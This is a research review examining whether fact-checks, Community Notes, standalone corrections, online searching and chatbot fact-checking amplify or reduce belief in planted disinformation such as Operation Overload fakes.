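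"Interacted" here means that the person had commented at least once. Many more may have read a debunk without commenting, so the study does not show that debunks failed to reach the other 98.8%.

Even the 1.2% is doubtful. Zollo and Quattrociocchi (2017) repeat it in *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* alongside figures that don't fit with it. They count 429,204 comments on the debunking posts and attribute 3.88% of them to conspiracy-polarised users. That is about 16,700 comments, too few for 117,736 people to have left one each. The two counts may classify users differently, but if the number of comments is right, at most 0.17% of the conspiracy-polarised users ever commented on a debunk.

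Users polarised towards science left 67% of the likes on the debunking posts, while users polarised towards conspiracy left 6.5%. Much of the active audience for these debunks had therefore shown little interest in conspiracy pages. They may still have heard the claims before, because many of the theories on such pages, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism, were already famous.

Zollo and colleagues also report that conspiracy-polarised users liked and commented on more conspiracy posts after first commenting on a debunk. They took this as a sign that debunking had strengthened these users' beliefs. But people who comment on a debunk are probably unusually committed already, and may be more active online than usual at the time. The study measured activity rather than belief, and had no randomly chosen group that never saw the debunks.

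### What happens to a post after someone checks it

A correction can change how far the original post travels and what its author does next, but the newest evidence on the second effect is discouraging. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 misleading posts that received a public Community Note with 28,886 similar posts for which users had proposed a note that X never displayed. The study used weekly counts of the posters' activity and found no detectable drop in misleading posts among those who had received a public note, relative to the others.

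*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) found that Facebook users whose posts belonged to a fact-checked story became less likely to share misinformation later. One of the researchers had worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at the news agency AFP and recorded 944 false or doubtful stories that the team considered. The study compared the stories that AFP checked with those it dropped for lack of time or firm evidence, according to Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement*.

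Fact-checking cut a story's circulation by about 8%, and posts in checked stories were more than twice as likely to be deleted. The whole reduction in circulation came from stories that AFP rated "False". Softer ratings did not measurably slow a story down, so a campaign may hope for a verdict of "partially true".

Facebook also labelled the posts that fact-checkers rated false and showed them to fewer people, so the 8% is the effect of the whole programme. An article on a fact-checker's own website, without a platform acting on it, might do less. Facebook's penalties may also help explain why its users changed their behaviour when authors on X did not. The comparison is also imperfect, because a story that AFP dropped for lack of evidence may spread differently from one that it could easily disprove.

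Slaughter and colleagues studied the posts themselves. They tracked 40,078 posts on X for which users proposed notes between March and June 2023, 6,757 of which received a public note. For each of these they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a public note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect of the note. Over the next 48 hours they found these average reductions:

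| | Growth after the note appeared | Total since the post was created |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Total engagement fell much less because most of it had happened before the note arrived. Notes helped most when they came early, and the reductions were larger for posts that had pictures or video or where the note's author objected to altered media. Both features are typical of Overload's fakes.

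These results are evidence against the fear that attaching a correction to a post makes more people look at it. They may not apply to obscure fakes, because the average post in the study would have had 2.89 million views without a note, and a note may work differently on a clip that two hundred people have seen. The study also can't measure publicity elsewhere, such as a newspaper article about the note.

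Other research on notes has produced conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one study that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, a later one by the same team that found no effect, and a third that found users gained likes and followers after receiving a note.

Delays in adding notes could explain part of the disagreement. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an analysis of over 2.2 million posts in which notes took an average of 24.29 hours to appear. A study that measures engagement only from the time a note appears can find a large effect, while one that looks at all engagement finds little or none. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) looked at all engagement, found no reduction when X expanded the programme, and suggested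 that the notes had come too late.

Ordinary users were much faster. In the analysis of 2.2 million posts, 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours. But a reply is easy to miss among hundreds of others, and under the ranking weights that X published, it could also help push the post up the feed.

The largest effect in a controlled test comes from *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022). During the 2019 European election campaign, the researchers showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party. Some participants also saw a fact-check, and others could choose whether to open one. In both groups, sharing of the false statements fell by about 45%. Because everyone saw the false statements, the experiment measures how people who have already seen a claim respond to a check, but not how many people would first hear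 of the claim through a published check.

### Hours lost to false requests

Nobody has published how many hours fact-checkers spend on Overload. The available figures are message counts. For example, Atanasova and colleagues found nearly 2,400 posts on X addressed to newsrooms and other organisations. UNN's *Wave of Russian fakes may strengthen EU Digital Services Act* gives an average of 2.6 false requests a day since September 2024. That average matches the 700 emails in CheckFirst's 2025 update if they arrived over about nine months.

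Even if one newsroom received all of them, an editor who recognised them and spent a minute on each would lose less than three minutes a day. But investigating every one could occupy a small team full time.

Fact-checkers' accounts suggest that the burden was modest and has shrunk. Misbar, an Arab fact-checking organisation, was among the fifty most targeted on X, but The New Arab reports that it received only 13 of these requests between September 2023 and January 2024. Misbar said the requests had not harmed its work, although it had replied three times that it would look into one.

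In Croatia, the staff of Faktograf at first thought the emails were genuine. A Montenegrin fact-checker told SEE Check that the emails had not disrupted his newsroom, though "every wasted minute could have been spent much more productively". By early 2025, these teams had learned from colleagues' warnings to ignore the messages. A Serbian colleague warned that months of harmless emails could still lull somebody into clicking on a link that installs spyware.

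These are the impressions of a few organisations, and a team might not know that the campaign had made it miss more important work. Writing the articles probably took more time than dealing with the emails. If each of the 250 articles took half a working day, fact-checkers and reporters spent 125 working days on those 50 fakes, much of it repeating one another's work.

### Readers who meet the fake in the debunk

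How many readers of a debunk had never come across the fake? No published study seems to have estimated this, although the worry about amplification depends on it. Simple arithmetic sometimes gives a minimum. Suppose *V* people saw the fake and *R* people read the debunk. Even if everyone who saw the fake also read the debunk, at least *R* − *V* readers must have been new to the story, so when *R* is larger than *V*

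share of new readers ≥ 1 − V/R

The invented hospital clip had 200 viewers and its debunk had 40,000 readers, so at least 99.5% of those readers had not already seen the clip. The formula doesn't help with the USAID video, because far more people saw it than would read a typical debunk. Anywhere from none to all of the debunk's readers could have already seen the video.

A publisher can estimate *R* from its own web traffic. *V* is harder to estimate because view counts include repeat visits and bots. If 110,200 views of a fake came from 110,200 different people, all 40,000 readers of the debunk could already have seen the fake. If only 1,000 real people had seen it, at least 97.5% of the debunk's readers had not.

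A fact-checking site could directly estimate how many of its readers had already seen the video by asking a random sample of them before the article loads. Some would misremember. The site would also have to report readers who arrive from a search engine separately from those who find the debunk in a feed, because the first group is more likely to have heard of the story. When both the fake and the debunk are on X, the company could make the estimate without a survey by comparing the accounts that were shown each one.

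## Experiments on whether corrections strengthen false beliefs

A debunk amplifies a false story when most of the debunk's readers hadn't heard the story before, but those readers may be no worse off. That depends on what they believe afterwards, which experiments can measure. Researchers randomly assign some people to read a correction and others not to, then ask both groups about the claim to see whether the correction strengthened belief in it.

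### Corrections that threaten a political belief

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported several cases in which a correction backfired among people whose politics inclined them to believe the claim. In the autumn of 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article quoting a speech by President George W. Bush about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion. All the students then rated how strongly they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them right before the troops arrived.

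Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed after reading the uncorrected article and 64% after reading the correction. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people silently argue against unwelcome information, and that those who argue hard enough end up with more reasons for their old view than they had before.

However, thirty-three people is a very small group. If the conservatives who read the correction had agreed at the same rate as those who didn't read it, only about four fewer would have agreed.

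The following spring, Nyhan and Reifler ran the experiment again with a simpler article and question. This time the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had not had the weapons. Conservatives may have stopped caring about the point by then, since the Bush administration was relying on other reasons for the war, or the new wording may have changed the result. In a footnote, Nyhan and Reifler mention another experiment, on a claim in Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, that produced no significant results important to the paper.

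Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. Some of the issues were polarised, the kind on which backfire seemed most likely, but they found no correction that triggered it. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks (*The backfire effect is elusive*, 2018), the corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, and made no clear difference on the rest.

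An earlier version of the paper, which covered 36 issues, did contain one backfire, again about Iraq's weapons. According to Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, the backfire disappeared when Wood and Porter phrased the same correction more simply.

So the man who is already sure the government is taking money from the health service may well reject the debunk of the hospital clip, but on this evidence, the debunk is unlikely to strengthen his belief in the clip.

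### Corrections that make a claim familiar

The evidence for familiarity backfire was always thinner. Its best-known demonstration is in an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. As Ecker and colleagues describe it, people read a flyer that listed "myths" and "facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later they misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts, and they had a worse opinion of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Researchers later advised journalists and educators to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it.

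Other researchers later tested the same flyer against a version that gave only the facts, and measured people's knowledge after a week. Every version reduced misconceptions, but the flyer that repeated the myths did best and the facts-only version did worst.

Pluviano and colleagues published stronger evidence for backfire in 2017. In their study of 120 people, a list of vaccine myths and facts appeared, after a week, to have increased belief in vaccine side effects and in a link with autism, and to have made people less willing to vaccinate. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the study with 380 people in Britain. They added a list that labelled the myths as myths but gave no facts, because they expected this format to be the most likely to backfire. None of the formats increased misconceptions immediately or after a week, and the list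 of myths and facts reduced them.

Why did the first studies find an effect that larger ones did not? Swire-Thompson and colleagues argue that unreliable measures can produce apparent backfire. An answer to a survey question partly reflects what the person believes and partly reflects chance, such as a misread word or a careless click. Suppose that beliefs vary between people with variance *b*, that chance adds variance *e* to each answer, and that *n* people in each group answer *k* questions about the same belief. Even if a correction does nothing, the averages of the two groups will typically differ by about

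√(2(b + e/k)/n)

If *b* and *e* are both 1, two groups of 16 people who answer a single question will typically differ by half a point. Nyhan and Reifler's conservatives were in groups of roughly that size and answered one question on a five-point scale. With 76 people per group and seven questions each, as in the 2023 vaccine study, the typical difference falls to 0.17 points.

Chance makes corrections look more effective than they are as often as it makes them look less effective. But a correction that appears to strengthen a myth is more surprising than one that appears slightly more effective than it is, so researchers are more likely to write up that result and other people are more likely to remember it.

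### Readers who first meet the claim in the correction

Most participants had heard the false claims that vaccines cause autism or that Iraq had hidden weapons long before these studies. A deliberately planted false claim may be new to people who read a correction of it, and the first encounter with a claim increases its familiarity the most. Familiarity backfire, in which a correction strengthens belief in a claim by making it more familiar, should therefore be most likely when people see the correction without having seen the claim.

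In 2020, Ecker and colleagues tested this in three experiments with a total of 1,718 people. They first asked a separate group to rate 48 obscure claims, and kept six true and six false ones that hardly anyone knew. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn.

In the first experiment, one group saw the claims as mock social media posts with no indication of whether they were true. A second group saw only fact-checks, a third saw the claims and then the fact-checks, and a fourth saw neither. The fact-checks came from an invented account called "Facts First", which the researchers introduced as independent and objective. Each one repeated the claim and added either "TRUE" with a green tick or "FALSE" with a red cross. The researchers left out explanations because details help people remember a correction, and they wanted to make backfire as likely as possible.

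A week later, all participants answered questions that tested indirectly whether they reasoned as if the claims were true. For example, for a claim about Facebook, they judged whether the company was investing in promoting inoffensive language. They then rated the claims themselves. Ecker and colleagues treated the indirect questions as the main measure because asking people about a claim also exposes them to it.

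The averages below are for the false claims, on scales from 0 to 10 where higher numbers mean more belief:

| One week later | Saw neither | Correction only | Claim only | Claim, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, reasoning | 5.06 | 5.40 | 5.31 | 5.04 |
| Experiment 1, belief | 4.38 | 4.39 | 4.81 | 3.86 |
| Experiment 2, reasoning | 5.01 | 4.99 | 5.51 | 4.98 |
| Experiment 2, belief | 4.29 | 3.99 | 5.06 | 3.82 |
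| Experiment 3, reasoning | 5.11 | 4.74 | – | – |
| Experiment 3, belief | 4.52 | 4.02 | – | – |

The first experiment, with 371 people, found a small backfire effect. People who had seen only the correction scored 0.34 points higher on the reasoning questions than people who had seen nothing. But the two groups' direct belief ratings were almost identical. The researchers had also recruited fewer people than they needed because of a misunderstanding.

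They repeated the test with 939 people, and the backfire disappeared. This time they also tested some people immediately after they read the material. At that point standalone corrections worked very well, lowering average belief to 2.37, compared with 4.29 for people who had seen nothing. Most of that benefit was gone within a week.

The third experiment compared only standalone corrections with no exposure. Some of its 408 participants had to memorise a complicated dot pattern while they read, which should have made the correction harder to remember later. The others had to memorise a simple pattern, and the correction lowered both their reasoning and belief scores, as the table shows. It made no reliable difference for participants with the complicated pattern (5.08 for reasoning and 4.16 for belief).

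When Ecker and colleagues combined the three experiments, the reasoning scores were about nine times more likely if standalone corrections had no effect than if they had one. The combined belief ratings were inconclusive, although they were lower on average among people who had read a correction.

These experiments are good evidence that a clear standalone correction doesn't leave its readers believing the claim. They are weaker evidence that it does those readers any good, since after a week their belief in the claim was about the same as if they had never heard of it. The correction may help them more if they come across the claim later, but the experiments didn't test this, because people who saw both always saw the claim first.

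Familiarity with the false claims may still have had some effect. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* (Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reminding people of a fake headline just before correcting it improved their memory of the correct details overall. But those who later forgot that the headline had been corrected remembered fewer of the true details and more of the false ones. This comparison isn't a fair test of the reminder, because people who forget a correction may also have read it carelessly. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, an eye-tracking study, supports the finding that repeating the false headline helps on average.

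### Denials that make readers suspicious

Autry and Duarte obtained the opposite result in 2021. Their participants read a story in which, for example, a man sees a car. Some read that the car "was not blue", although nobody had suggested that it was. They later relied more on the idea of a blue car than participants who had read nothing about its colour.

Autry and Duarte thought that earlier experiments had missed this because the corrections in those experiments denied something the reader already had in mind, or presented the claim in full before marking it false. They argued that an unexpected denial takes more effort to understand, and that this effort makes the denied idea more memorable. But their finding came from a single story, and it was not statistically significant in a second experiment with a wider range of stories.

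Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that readers found the denials odd. People normally mention things for a reason, so a reader told that a car was not blue may conclude that somebody had grounds for thinking it was. Prike and colleagues therefore wrote news reports in which a denial would seem natural. In one, a Tokyo football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says this was not because of a failed drug test.

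In the first of their three experiments, 276 participants answered open questions, such as what a good headline for the report would be. The researchers counted how often the answers relied on the false explanation. People who had read only the denial did not rely on the false explanation significantly more than people who had read neither.

In the second experiment, 604 people answered on rating scales instead. Standalone denials reduced reliance on the false explanation when people were tested immediately. After a week, the denials had no effect in either direction, which matches what Ecker and colleagues found with their obscure claims.

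For the third experiment, Prike and colleagues chose two reports with believable denials, about a house fire and a car crash, and two with denials that people tended to distrust. In one of the distrusted denials, a city spokesperson said that the cost of building a sports arena had not caused the city's budget deficit. Among 276 readers, the believable denials worked on the rating scales. The distrusted ones had no effect on the ratings but backfired in the open answers. One participant wrote that officials were denying the arena's role, "so it is probably due to the sports arena".

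This result supports only limited conclusions. People who have never heard of an explanation almost never mention it in an open answer, so their score is close to zero and a denial can hardly lower it. The stadium and footballer stories also differed in more than how much people trusted the denials, so another difference may have produced the result. And some of the readers who distrusted the city spokesperson were being sensible, because when an interested party denies a claim that nobody has made, the denial can be real evidence that the claim is true.

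A good fact-check gives readers less reason for suspicion because it explains who made the claim and where it is circulating. A ministry that announced, unprompted, that it had no plans to close twelve hospitals would be more like the city spokesperson. If the public first hears of a planted fake through an official denial, the fake could gain some credibility even though the denial is true.

### What readers think other people believe

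Most of these experiments used invented stories or obscure trivia and lasted a week at most. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) used false claims that had actually circulated about the 2024 Paris Olympics, some of them political. One concerned a supposed CIA warning about the metro, the sort of story that Operation Overload produces.

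Just before the Games, people in France, South Africa and the United States rated the accuracy of three false posts and three true ones, reading a fact-check after each. About three weeks later they rated the same posts again, mixed with new ones. The researchers analysed answers from 606 people, who rated the fact-checked falsehoods as very slightly less accurate than new falsehoods, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the six false claims showed a significant backfire. The fact-checks clearly reduced belief in two of them, one about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination and one about an energy drink, and the reduction lasted. However, participants rated each false post before seeing the verdict, so these were not purely standalone corrections.

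The fact-checks did change what participants thought other people believed. Participants estimated that about 56 in 100 of their fellow citizens would believe a falsehood they had seen checked, compared with 54 in 100 for a new one. Wack and colleagues call this an "illusory consensus". The effect was small and statistically significant only among the Americans, but it makes sense, since people may assume that nobody would bother to correct a claim unless others believed it.

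This matters more for some of Overload's fakes. The invented graffiti attacking President Zelensky is meant to show that people in Western cities have turned against Ukraine. Someone who reads several debunks could accept that every photograph was forged and still get the impression that such feelings are common.

### Unlabelled posts and corrected users

A label on one post can affect how people judge the posts around it. In experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, which Wack and colleagues summarise, participants saw headlines, only some of which carried a warning that they were false. Participants judged the headlines without a warning to be more accurate, apparently because they assumed someone had checked those too. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect, and found that marking true headlines as "verified" could counter it.

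An attacker can exploit this by making more fakes than anyone can label. If a platform labels one of the thirty versions of the hospital clip, people who see another version may take the missing label as a sign that it is real. Claim matching could reduce the problem by finding the other versions. The effect also makes an unlabelled fake riskier on a platform that labels many others, since its users expect a warning.

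Confirming that a post is true seems to do a lot of good, although labelling everything that is true would be impractical. In the Olympics study, people who had seen a fact-check confirm a true statement still rated it as more accurate three weeks later than true statements that were new to them, by around 0.9 standard deviations. This was far larger than any effect the fact-checks had on false claims.

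In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) had other accounts publicly correct 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. According to MIT News, the corrected users then retweeted lower-quality, more partisan news, and their retweets contained more toxic language. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change in these ways.

The experiment did not measure whether anyone believed the corrected story more, so this is not a backfire effect. Mosleh and colleagues had considered beforehand that a correction might make people defensive or lead them to think about their social standing instead of accuracy. Either could explain why the change appeared only in retweets, which take less thought than original posts.

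The newer study of Community Notes on X, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, found no overall change in the original posts of users who received a note, but a minority may have reacted badly. The study looked separately at the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts an AI model had rated most misleading. After their first note, these accounts published 10.2% more posts than comparable accounts without one. They also published an estimated 8.3% more misleading posts, but this increase was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the number of comparisons they made. The share of their posts that was misleading did not change, so they seem to have posted more of both misleading and other content.

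When a fake is planted, this risk applies to real users who share it because they believe it. A private correction might spare them the embarrassment, but both studies looked at public corrections, so they can't show whether it would.

### Planted fakes outside the laboratory

These experiments presented corrections under more favourable conditions than the real world does. In the 2020 experiments, each fact-check stayed on the screen for at least three seconds, with the verdict in large letters next to the claim. Many people see the debunk of the hospital clip as a headline in a feed or a cropped still image. Those who miss the verdict are closer to the group that saw only the claim. In the second experiment, that group's belief a week later was 0.77 points higher than that of people who had seen nothing.

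That allows a rough estimate of how many careless readers a debunk can afford. In the same experiment, people who saw only the correction ended up 0.30 points below those who had seen nothing. If everyone who reads a debunk is new to the claim, a share *s* of them miss the verdict, and the rest respond like the people in the experiment, their average belief changes by

0.77s − 0.30(1 − s)

The result is above zero once *s* exceeds about 28%. With the reasoning scores, the threshold is only about 4%, because after a week the correction had almost no lasting benefit to offset the harm. Neither figure is precise, and the 0.30-point drop was not statistically significant. But both suggest that even a correction that does no harm when seen in full can do some damage overall if enough people see only part of it.

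Overload's videos carry the logos of real broadcasters, whereas the mock posts in the 2020 experiments came from invented accounts with a single letter as their profile picture. A still from a fake BBC report could persuade people in a way that a line of text about unicorns does not. But *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news, found that people were more sceptical of headlines with pictures than of headlines alone, and no better or worse at telling true from false. The meta-analysis covered ordinary news headlines, so it does not show how people respond to a cropped debunk.

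Whether a correction backfires may depend most on whether readers trust the checker. Participants in the 2020 experiments had no reason to dislike "Facts First", but many real readers have firm opinions about the BBC or the fact-checkers who work with Facebook. Wack and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks from political opponents were more likely to backfire, and Prike and colleagues found their only sign of backfire among denials that people distrusted. If VIGINUM is right that Overload mainly aims to discredit Western media and fact-checkers, the campaign could make their corrections more likely to backfire by reducing trust in them.

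Real readers may also see several debunks of the same fake. Ecker and colleagues advise against repeating a falsehood more often than the correction requires, but they also cite an experiment in which several retractions worked better than one. They worry more about the subject that a correction brings to mind. When an official says that there are "no plans for a carbon tax", listeners may believe it and still start to think of climate policy as a threat to their income. A reader of the hospital debunk could likewise accept that no hospital is closing and still start to see military spending as taking money from the health budget, which may have been the purpose of the clip. The experiments would not have detected this, because their questions covered only the claim itself.

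Participants also could not check the correction against other sources. Outside the laboratory, a reader who is unsure about a debunk can search for the claim online and may find pages that support it.

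## Experiments on people who look a claim up

Someone who sees the hospital clip before anyone has debunked it may search for the story online. Government agencies, civil society groups and social media companies all recommend searching to check suspicious news. But a search can also turn up more bad evidence, and in the largest set of experiments on the question, searching made people more likely to believe false stories.

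### Searching for a story in its first days

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on Americans, run between November 2019 and November 2021. The researchers picked the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and usually sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

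The search instructions asked people to use keywords to find the best available evidence from someone other than the article's author. If no source they trusted had covered the claim, they were to take the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". This wording may have encouraged people to rely on bad pages, but an additional experiment with different instructions gave similar results.

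| Experiment | Design | Rise in the share of false articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One group searched, another did not | 5.7 points |
| 2 | The same people rated an article before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Like the second, with the same articles three to five months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Like the second, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Separate groups again, with a browser extension recording Google results | 10.7 points |

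In the first experiment, people who did not search rated false articles as true roughly 30% of the time, and searching increased that rate by about a fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had been wrong switched the other way.

The second, third and fourth experiments had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so part of the change may have come from looking at the article a second time. The first and fifth experiments avoided this problem, but in the fifth, 62% of the people assigned to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the others.

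A bigger reservation is that the fact-checkers often disagreed. Searching did less harm when most of them considered the article false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the rise was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. The effect may therefore be smaller for a plain forgery like the hospital clip than for a slanted article with some truth in it.

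Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, with the largest gains for true stories from low-quality sites. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) reports a similar pattern among 183 young people, whose accuracy after searching rose by 69% on true items and fell by 16% on false ones. People who look up a story usually find something that agrees with it, which helps those who mostly look up true stories but not someone looking up a planted fake.

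### Data voids and borrowed phrases

The recordings from the fifth experiment suggest that the bad evidence came from unreliable sites in the search results. Aslett and colleagues counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 on NewsGuard's reliability scale for news sites, which runs from 0 to 100. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. People who saw many unreliable results believed false articles more often than people who had not searched, while those who saw only highly rated sites believed them about as often as people who had not searched.

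Nobody assigned people to good or bad results at random, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of this. Even excellent results did not reduce belief, perhaps because a page from a reliable newspaper may cover the same subject without mentioning the false claim.

A data void makes bad results more likely. Aslett and colleagues take the idea from a 2019 report by Golebiewski and Boyd for the research institute Data & Society. One can form when a publisher coins a phrase that reliable outlets have no reason to use, repeats it in story after story, and sympathetic sites copy the stories. When a reader searches for the phrase, nearly all the results come from the publisher or the copyists, so several sites appear to agree. Fact-checkers may take days or weeks to add a page of their own, and they never get to most false stories.

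One article in the experiment had a headline beginning "U.S. faces engineered famine". Participants who searched for "engineered famine" had a 63% chance of seeing at least one unreliable site. Searches that included "famine" but not "engineered famine" returned no unreliable sites. The word "famine" leads to pages by people who write about food supplies, while "engineered famine" leads mostly to pages by people who already believe that someone is planning one.

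People who plant a false story can choose its distinctive words and publish pages containing them in advance. Operation Overload's stories appear on Telegram channels and the Pravda network's sites before most journalists hear of them. Someone who searches for "twelve hospitals closure plan" could find only planted pages, whereas a search for the health ministry's hospital budget would probably lead to the ministry.

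About 9% of the queries in the fifth experiment were an article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of the other queries. Some of that gap exists because searching for a copied headline finds the original article, but the figures are still 57% and 18% when the original is excluded. Because copying was rare, it accounts for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site, so warning people not to paste headlines would leave most of the problem in place.

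Using even some of a headline's words in a search seems to matter too. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the queries and found that people who ended up believing a false article had used more of its headline's words. People who recognised it as false used fewer from the start, and fewer still in later queries. They also made slightly more queries, an average of 1.8 against 1.5 for those who believed it.

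Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to teach these habits. They showed 200 people a search page, which for most of them included a tip, such as to use their own words, make several queries or read all the results before writing another query. None of the tips significantly improved the reliability of the sites people found. Careful searchers may do better because of who they are, and a short tip doesn't make other people search carefully.

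### Experiments in which searching lowered belief

In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) found the opposite in Japan. They tested the claim that Korean residents make up more than 20% of the country's welfare recipients. The true figure is about 1.7%. The 510 participants in the 2015 experiment spent five to ten minutes searching, half of them about this claim and half about an unrelated claim on online shopping. Afterwards, 25.6% of those who had looked up the welfare claim believed it, compared with 37.9% of those who had looked up the other claim.

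A second experiment in 2017, with 2,189 people, confirmed the result. Searching reduced belief even among participants told to look for information they would find agreeable.

Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, showed about a hundred people in Switzerland misleading videos on COVID vaccination. Participants could then search online for as long as they liked while an eye tracker recorded what they read. After searching, they found the videos less credible. Only about 8% of the pages they read contained outright falsehoods, even though many of their queries about vaccination were negative. But everyone searched, so we can't tell from this study how much the ratings would have fallen without searching.

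The age of the claims can't fully explain why these results differ from those of the American experiments. The Japanese claim had been around for years, but Aslett and colleagues found almost the same harm when they reused their articles months later. It may matter more whether anyone reliable has answered the claim. The Japanese government publishes welfare statistics, and some of the Swiss participants found fact-checks by CORRECTIV. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, also found that searching helped when they used claims that fact-checkers had mostly dealt with already. People who searched judged 73.2% of the claims correctly, compared with 59.1% for people who had read unrelated news. The searchers joined the study later than the others, so this was not a fully randomised comparison.

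People also searched much harder in some experiments than in others. The Swiss participants spent 17 minutes on average and made about six queries. The Japanese participants had to search for at least five minutes. Most of the American participants in the fifth experiment seem to have made one or two queries.

The effect of searching also depends on how likely people were to believe the claim beforehand. In the first Japanese experiment, the whole improvement came from people who disliked South Korea. About 50% of them believed the claim without looking it up, against 26% of those who did look it up. Among people who liked South Korea, the figures were 23% and 25%. If searching draws people towards what they find online, it will help those who were likely to believe a falsehood and may hurt those who were not. Belief rose from about 30% to 36% in the first American experiment, and fell from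 43% to 36% in the second Japanese one among people given the original instructions. The claims were too different for the shared 36% to mean much, but searching can raise belief in one group and lower it in another while leaving both equally misinformed.

A planted fake has most of the features that made searching harmful in these experiments on the morning it appears. It is new, there is no reliable page debunking it yet, and many of the people who see it are doubtful enough to check. But it is often a simple forgery, which the broadcaster it is attributed to can disown.

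The Japanese participants who looked up the welfare claim found the right answer but felt slightly colder towards Koreans afterwards, probably because they had read so many hostile pages while searching.

### Asking a language model

People can now ask a chatbot about a claim instead of searching for themselves. In the first large experiment on this, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), 2,159 Americans each saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but recognised only three of the true ones as true. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13.

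ChatGPT's answers did not make people significantly better or worse overall at telling true headlines from false. But people became 12.8 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines ChatGPT called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about. Fact-checks by humans widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly by making people believe more of the true ones.

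DeVerna later told PsyPost that this version of ChatGPT was outdated (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used GPT-5.1 with live web search. Its 705 participants rated headlines, questioned the chatbot about them and rated them again. The researchers gave the chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant and restricted it to news sites with the same slant, although it also had to cite fact-checkers where possible. It still judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the slant and the type of headline.

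Average trust changed as follows, on a five-point scale:

| Headline and verdict | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |

These figures suggest that a chatbot can make quite a few mistakes and still do good on average. If it wrongly calls a share *e* of false headlines true and gets the rest right, the first experiment implies that average trust in false headlines changes by

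0.45e − 0.78(1 − e)

This stays below zero until *e* reaches about 63%. But the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, so each had already been fact-checked. An attacker with a new fake is looking for cases where the chatbot fails, and the average doesn't protect against those.

The benefit also fades. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, people who read an AI system's verdict and evidence judged 84% of claims correctly immediately afterwards. Ten days later, they got 57.5% of the same claims right, and on new claims they did no better than people who had read unrelated news. People who had searched for themselves got 77.1% of the new claims right, but fewer than half of that group returned for the follow-up, and those who did may have been more capable or motivated.

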